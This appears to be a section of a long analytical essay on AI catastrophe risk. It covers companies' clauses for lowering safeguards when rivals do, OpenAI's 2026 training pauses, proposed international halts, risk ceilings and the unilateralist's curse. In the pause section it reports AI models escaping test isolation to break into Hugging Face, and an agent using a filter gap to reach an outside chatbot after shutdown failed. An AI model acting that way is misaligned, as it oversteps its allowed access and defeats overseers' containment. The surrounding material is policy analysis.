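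In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

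Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its 2026 policy uses similar reasoning in its marginal risk analysis. Google says in its September 2025 framework that some protections help society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The framework also allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

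The reasoning behind these clauses is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a company may not make anyone safer by spending time and money to stop its own model from giving the same help. Williams and colleagues accept that this seems reasonable at first, but they show how much a company has to know before relying on it.

The company must establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that its protections are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Judging a competitor's model from its published results is even harder, and competitors often keep their protections secret. Companies' bias towards their own planners can also affect this comparison.

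Even with perfect information, total risk can rise. A terrorist may not know which model would help most, may find it hard to switch, or may get further by using two models together. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second company that drops its protections exposes more people to such advice. The risks of losing control of two systems also add up, as they did when approvers and a rival both acted. The clauses are therefore weakest for the kind of danger an unverifiable plan involves.

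Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could fall. One careless company could trigger a sudden drop as the others lower their protections to keep up. Or many small changes could add up without anyone noticing. Suppose five companies each loosen their rules twice, and each change raises the total risk by 10%, which nobody considers meaningful. After all ten changes, the total risk would be 2.6 times as high.

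OpenAI's promise to stay above the weaker competitor limits the damage but doesn't set a minimum standard. If every company but one made the same promise, they could all lower their standards to just above that company's. According to the brief, no airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Suppose a worker was employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his fatal disease. Each company can truthfully say that he would have become ill without its contribution. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some countries would hold all five liable anyway. A developer that argued after a disaster that a rival would have caused one regardless might also be held liable. If developers expected this, the threat of liability would act as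 a private penalty of the kind Tan proposes, at least for disasters after which courts still function.

The brief recommends only that companies, industry bodies and policymakers study the practice further before anyone accepts it as a good one, and it leaves detailed remedies to later work. This is modest, given how serious its criticisms are. Tan's model suggests a stronger measure, penalizing a company for weakening its protections even when a competitor's are weaker.

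### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 offers some evidence about whether a leading competitor will stop on its own. In July, its models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold.

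OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic did not join in. According to Axios, it had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent working on a training task used a gap in the network's filters to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reports, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

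OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the incident and added further barriers. These dates come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the incident happened and planned a new one. It now trains these models without internet access, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

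According to Condon, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. Its condition for resuming did not mention competitors. Anthropic had meanwhile made changes after its own incidents. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

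A player in Tan's race would not have stopped, so the pauses are evidence against the assumption that a rival always deploys, though not strong evidence. Eleven days is a short time for a competitor to exploit. OpenAI also paused training while it kept selling its existing products, whereas Tan's model is about a single irreversible deployment with an enormous prize.

OpenAI also had private reasons to stop. The Hugging Face attack had led to a Senate investigation, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. Consequences like these fall on the company responsible and not on its competitors, so they work like the penalty in Tan's second remedy.

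They also help test another of Tan's predictions, that a limited disaster will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞, and the incident seems to have changed the company's behaviour. But it probably did so by giving OpenAI more to lose from carelessness, which is consistent with the prediction. Fear of a shared catastrophe may also have played a part, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

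Approvers estimating what a rival will do in the next few weeks should take these pauses seriously, particularly if the rival has just had an embarrassing incident. The pauses are much weaker evidence of what it would do over a year with a decisive prize in reach. Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard companies find it to verify alignment internally.

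### An agreed international halt

A company can also try to change the situation it has to choose in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading companies and government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

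One proposal is for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the development of more dangerous AI until it can continue without catastrophic risk. Members would limit the computation used for training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and their use. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

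An effective halt would help approvers more than any improvement in their own estimates. In the earlier example, a halt that cut the rival's chance of acting from 90% to 10% would raise the break-even probability from 27.5% to 87.5%. The approvers could then refuse a plan from a planner they doubted without feeling that they were letting someone worse decide the future.

A halt can hold even if its members aren't certain that everyone is complying. The two companies from the start of this section would keep to one as long as each thought the other less than 56% likely to break it. But that threshold falls quickly if there is a prize for winning.

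| Extra value of winning with an aligned planner | Suspicion at which a member breaks the halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.4 | It breaks the halt even if it trusts the other |

Fairly crude inspections would be enough if the prize were small, but if it were large, even perfect inspections would fail unless breaking the agreement carried a penalty. An agreement is also harder to sustain with more members. If five other members are each 10% likely to cheat, the chance that at least one will is 41%, as with the five rivals earlier. That is more than a member would tolerate with a prize of 0.2.

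Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will does not exist. They also warn that progress in AI could weaken the agreement. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous system with less computation, a fixed limit on computation would protect less each year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. The agreement's ban on research is meant to slow this progress, but finding out what a few researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips.

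Recent political events are only slightly encouraging. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. But according to Condon, Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. His statement is a strong reason to doubt that a halt will come soon. It also suggests that he sees the prize for winning as large, and a halt is hardest to keep when the prize is seen that way.

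The timing of the halt also matters for approvers, because the agreement limits training and research, and a planner that already exists needs neither to propose a plan. If a member had built one before the halt began, the others would also have to monitor how that member used the planner's advice, and chip inspections would reveal little about that.

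## Are some risks unacceptable whatever the alternative?

So far, the confidence approvers need has depended partly on what rivals do. A risk ceiling, which is a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, removes that dependence because it stays the same whatever anyone else does. Approvers must refuse a plan that exceeds it, even if they believe refusing is more dangerous.

Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, comes close to proposing a limit on acceptable risk in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He compares decisions about AI to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion. Some physicists had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and calculations before the test seemed to rule this out. Saunders could accept the test because the evidence was overwhelming, but he would have opposed it if the evidence had been much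 weaker. He isn't sure where the limit was, but thinks a one in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Gowers notes that a 0.1% change in the chance of extinction is worth more than eight million lives on average.

The history is more complicated than Saunders suggests. One of his readers pointed out that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. Fermi also jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have cancelled the tests if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any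 calculation could have produced that figure. The physicists' analysis gave good reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton made the number up "off the top of his head". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which calls the chance of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", gives Compton's limit as three in 100,000.

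### Where a ceiling and a comparison disagree

Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but is certain to stop a rival who would otherwise have a 40% chance of causing one. By the relative-risk argument, the approvers should act, because the plan halves the risk. A ceiling of one in 1,000 would still rule the plan out, because 20% is 200 times that limit.

Saunders also suggests a safety margin. He would not accept benefits only 1.1 times as large as the downsides, but ten times might be enough. If we apply the tenfold margin to risk, the approvers may act only when the risk they create is at most a tenth of the risk they remove.

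| Action risk | Inaction risk | Relative-risk argument | Tenfold margin | Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Act | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3% | 40% | Act | Act | Refuse |
| 0.05% | 40% | Act | Act | May act |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | Act | Refuse | May act |

A commenter objected that a tenfold margin would cripple honest developers by almost never letting them do anything that might cause great harm, but allowed that the rule might still be a good one. Another suggested asking how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, and how much they agreed. Saunders then dropped the tenfold margin for risks of this kind and suggested something more like 95% confidence, after allowing for bias, that acting does more good than harm. This tests how sure the approvers are of their comparison, so it would let them take the 20% risk if they were sure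 enough of both figures.

Saunders doesn't defend a strict ceiling on AI risk. Ideally, he would want proof that a system's risk is acceptably low, however useful the system is. But he fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to provide that proof, so he expects that people will have to weigh safety against benefits.

### If refusing is more dangerous

With eight billion people alive, refusing in the 20% and 40% case leads, on average, to 1.6 billion more deaths than acting. If both figures are right, no argument for the ceiling changes that difference.

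The usual answer is that the risk estimates are often wrong. Saunders wants principles that work in many possible worlds, "including worlds in which you are wrong". He points out that people had plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project and for dropping the bomb on Japan, in each case accepting one horror to prevent a worse one. In the example, if there is an even chance that the rival would never have acted, the real risk of inaction is 20% and the case for acting disappears. Approvers who can see this should correct their estimate. A ceiling is for approvers who can't see it, much as people decide before a party not to drive home because they may misjudge their sobriety later.

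A ceiling can also lower the risk from rivals, but only if the rivals keep to one too.

Kent discusses an older argument that resembles the relative-risk argument. Some physicists thought a new collider experiment's risk of destroying the Earth was acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from asteroids, which Kent puts at around one in a billion a year. He replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally. This reply works against anyone who wants to add a small risk to a large one, as the physicists did, since the collider would not have reduced the risk from asteroids. But it is a poor answer to approvers whose plan would replace a 40% risk with a 20% one.

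### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

A mountaineer may accept a 20% chance of dying because the life is his own, but AI developers are risking everyone's lives. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made much the same complaint in Fortune (2026).

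But people constantly impose risks on others without asking. If everyone affected had a veto, nobody could drive a car or open a factory. Driving is acceptable partly because the risks are small and mutual, nearly everyone benefits, and victims can claim compensation. A 20% chance of extinction is a large risk that a few people impose on everyone else, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

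A harder objection to answer is that refusing also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and a larger one. If most people would choose a 20% risk over a 40% one, the approvers could say they were doing what most people would want. Surgeons reason this way about unconscious patients because they can't ask them, and they know the odds from earlier operations. But the approvers could ask the public, or at least its representatives, who might not believe the figures. So the consent argument supports asking people more than it supports any particular ceiling on risk. If a well-informed public agreed to the 20% risk, the argument would no longer count against it.

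### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people think killing is worse than failing to save. A surgeon may not kill a healthy person to give five patients the organs they need. On this view, a catastrophe the approvers cause is worse than one they fail to prevent.

Let k be how many times worse it is. The approvers should then act only if

k × action risk < inaction risk

If someone thinks causing a catastrophe is k times as bad as letting one happen, they should refuse a plan with a 20% risk of catastrophe when inaction carries a 40% risk and k is above 2. If k is 10, they should act only when inaction is at least ten times as risky as the plan. Since the risk of inaction can't be more than 100%, they should also refuse any plan with a risk above 1/k, whatever the alternative. Someone who would refuse a 1 in 1,000 risk even when the alternative was certain catastrophe must therefore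 think k is at least 1,000. Few people would say that causing an ordinary death is that much worse than letting one happen.

The comparison with the surgeon is also weaker than it looks, because the organ donor dies for the sake of other people, while in the AI case both risks fall on everyone. A closer comparison is a patient who has a 40% chance of dying from a disease and a 20% chance of dying from the operation that cures it. Nobody would blame the surgeon for operating. Unlike that surgeon, the approvers don't have the consent of the people they put at risk, and they don't know whether their plan would stop the rival. Those differences are serious, but they concern consent and evidence rather than the distinction between causing and allowing harm. That distinction justifies a margin, but probably not one as large as 1,000.

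### Does it matter that someone else would have done it?

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, whose colleague offers him a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams complained that a morality based only on consequences makes it obvious that George should accept, and so leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he does himself.

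"It would have happened anyway" is a weak excuse. A commenter on Saunders's essay gave the example of three people who shoot a man in the head at the same moment. Each bears much of the responsibility, even though the other two bullets would have killed him. The five asbestos companies described earlier are in a similar position.

The relative-risk argument instead claims that acting prevents something worse. This is more like the defence of a captain who throws cargo overboard to save the ship, which people accept if the storm was real and nothing milder would have worked. Approvers who rely on it therefore need good evidence about their rival and have to show that they tried the alternatives. Saunders similarly wants developers to keep accurate intelligence about their competitors and at least attempt to negotiate. The defence looks much worse when two companies use it against each other,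 because each helps create the danger that the other cites.

### The dangerous valley

A ceiling on risk can also protect the public from developers who calculate correctly but count only their own gains and losses. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how better alignment can then make everyone less safe. A developer won't deploy an obviously dangerous system, since the developer would suffer too. Deploying a very well aligned system is mostly safe. The "dangerous valley" lies between these two cases, where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit but not safe enough for society.

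In the earlier example of a company that received the whole benefit of a plan but bore only a hundredth of the harm, the company's break-even probability was about 50% and society's was 99%. The valley is everything between those figures. If the alignment probability is 40%, the company refuses and nobody is hurt. If researchers then raise it to 70%, the company acts, and the expected value for society is

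0.7 − 0.3 × 99 = −29

The planner has become safer, but the public is much worse off than when the company refused to act on its plan. More alignment research helps the public only if it raises the probability that the planner is aligned above 99%.

Guest and colleagues still consider alignment research extremely valuable. They recommend requiring licences that a regulator can withhold, sharing very large profits, and reducing the number of people who can deploy dangerous systems, for instance by protecting models from theft. In the example, a regulator could close the valley with a 1% ceiling on the chance of misalignment. A ceiling the company set for itself would be less reliable, because the company would lose money by keeping to it.

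### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who care only about the common good can act too often. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider an action that any one of several people can take alone. If the action is harmful and each of N people has an independent probability x of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − x)^N

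If any one of five people can act on a plan alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its risk acceptable, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is 41%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and is the one most likely to be wrong.

If the five voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong for the decision to be wrong, and the chance of that is 0.9%. But voting wouldn't help if all five relied on the same misleading test.

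People who can't communicate can correct for the unilateralist's curse by being more cautious. Each should imagine that all the others have rejected the plan, and ask whether it still seems good. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of the action varies as much as people's errors in estimating it. If there are two people, each should then act only if the action looks better than neutral by at least 0.54 standard deviations. If there are four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

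This conflicts with the relative-risk argument, in which more rivals are a reason to be bolder. The right advice depends on what would happen if the approvers held back. If everyone else would hold back too, the approvers have probably misjudged the plan. If someone else would certainly act, somebody's planner will determine the outcome anyway. Approvers who wrongly believe that someone else would act make the curse worse. If fear of the others raised each person's chance of wrongly acting from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one acted would rise from 41% to 67%.

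The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has mostly been good for the world. The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. The paper replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. Ellsberg's example is also weak evidence about plans that could kill everyone, because the world could have recovered if he had been wrong.

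### Who should have the authority to approve?

Saunders wants developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can. At a minimum, they should involve people with no money or power at stake. If a risk affects the whole world, they should ideally consult people in other countries as well as their own government. He criticises the Manhattan Project for keeping most of Congress uninformed.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw a similar lesson from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of doing both and of using an arms race to justify weaker limits. They point out that the United States developed its nuclear safety limits during an actual arms race. Their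 point is fair for power stations but less persuasive for a plan meant to decide the race itself, because the closest precedent for that is the atomic bomb, which the Manhattan Project's leaders tested on their own authority.

National approval might not be enough. According to the published paper on the curse, if each country decides for itself, the country with the most favourable view of a plan is the most likely to allow it. An international vote limited to those able to act would exclude anyone who had decided against building a planner because it seemed too dangerous. Including everyone affected would be fairer, but one commenter on Saunders's essay warned that people who answer to a very large audience end up answering to its lowest common denominator. The commenter preferred a small group of trusted auditors who work in public view. Saunders admitted that he had become less optimistic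 about broad authority.

A workable compromise might be for elected governments to set the maximum acceptable risk in advance and for independent experts to judge whether a plan stays within it. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Kent also wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, because scientists who want to go ahead tend to accept whatever risk they have calculated.

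### How low should a ceiling be?

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell proposes a ceiling on extinction risk based on nuclear safety. He argues that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which is correct only if the present risk is one in 1,000. But the same article cites technology executives who put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% to 25%, which would make AI at least ten million times too dangerous.

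Other industries also set strict limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

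These limits can't simply be applied to extinction, because they may limit either each person's risk or total deaths. Starr suggested a maximum risk from nuclear power of about one in 10,000 a year for each person. An extinction risk of that size would meet his limit, but it would mean an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Kent counts total deaths, starting from a British radiation rule that allows at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. If extinction risk may cause only the same average number of deaths, its limit is about one in a million billion per year. Counting future generations would make that limit ten million times stricter.

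| Limit, if applied to extinction | Probability | Average deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Level Saunders thinks probably too high | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| Starr's maximum, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Compton's limit, as Kent reports it | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| UK nuclear "broadly acceptable" level, per year | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Russell's range | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 8 to 80 |
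| Kent's limit, per year | 1 in a million billion | 0.000008 |

Critics told Kent that limits as strict as his would stop progress. He answered that a little more research could often reduce a risk greatly, and that not every interesting experiment has to go ahead. Both replies are reasonable, but a limit of one in a million billion would forbid many things that nobody considers reckless.

A ceiling also has to limit the total risk from all developers over a period of time. If ten companies each approved one plan a month, and every plan had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be 70%.

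Current rules for AI rarely include a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that proposed red lines are mostly qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. xAI's safety framework refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but doesn't specify what probability counts as non-trivial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore gives the framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers.

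Anthropic's draft of a US law would let the government block a model only if at least 50 people faced imminent serious harm or death, or if the model might cause $1 billion in damage, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before anyone flies in it. If nobody can check a plan, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

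### Could a plan that nobody can check meet a ceiling?

Approvers would have to rely on evidence about the planner, and Saunders ranks the kinds a developer might offer. The best is mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI. The second, a theory that gives precise risks as nuclear physics does, is probably impossible too. The third is a safety argument that scientists broadly accept, together with tests, and the fourth is extensive testing that finds nothing dangerous. The weakest is "vibes", the impression of people who have used the system a little and seen nothing wrong.

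Testing alone would have to be very thorough to keep the risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling. In the earlier table of pass rates, 99.9% confidence in a planner required a test that misaligned planners pass at most about 0.2% of the time. Approvers with a ceiling of one in 1,000 would need a test that good even if only a misaligned planner would cause a catastrophe. To be 95% sure they had one, they would have to try it on about 1,350 deliberately misaligned models and catch every one. For a ceiling of one in 100 million, they would have to try it on about 135 million models and again catch them all.

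A theoretical argument could give a much lower figure, but the argument itself may be wrong. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the plan would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is at least one in 10,000, however low the argument's figure. This has happened with nuclear power. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) notes that some calculations put reactor failures at one in a million years of operation. At that rate, even one failure would have been unlikely in the roughly 15,000 years that reactors have run in total, but there have been several. Reactors tend to fail in ways nobody had thought of, and people could overlook even more in a plan they don't understand.

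Approvers have a better chance of meeting a ceiling if they can show that the harm is limited without having to understand the plan. Physicists tried this with the collider, arguing that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Kent showed that even this argument depended on uncertain assumptions, and the resulting limits on the risk ranged from one in 100,000 to about two in 100 billion. For an AI plan, the equivalent would be to show that nothing the plan can affect could kill everyone, whatever the planner intends. This might be possible for a bridge design or a change to an isolated computer system. It is very unlikely to be possible for a plan to build self-copying machines or stop every rival, because a plan powerful enough to do either could also do enormous harm.

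A ceiling anywhere near Russell's would in practice ban plans of that kind. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligent AI outright. Nobody can currently tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but inspectors could enforce such a law without doing so. Lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence.
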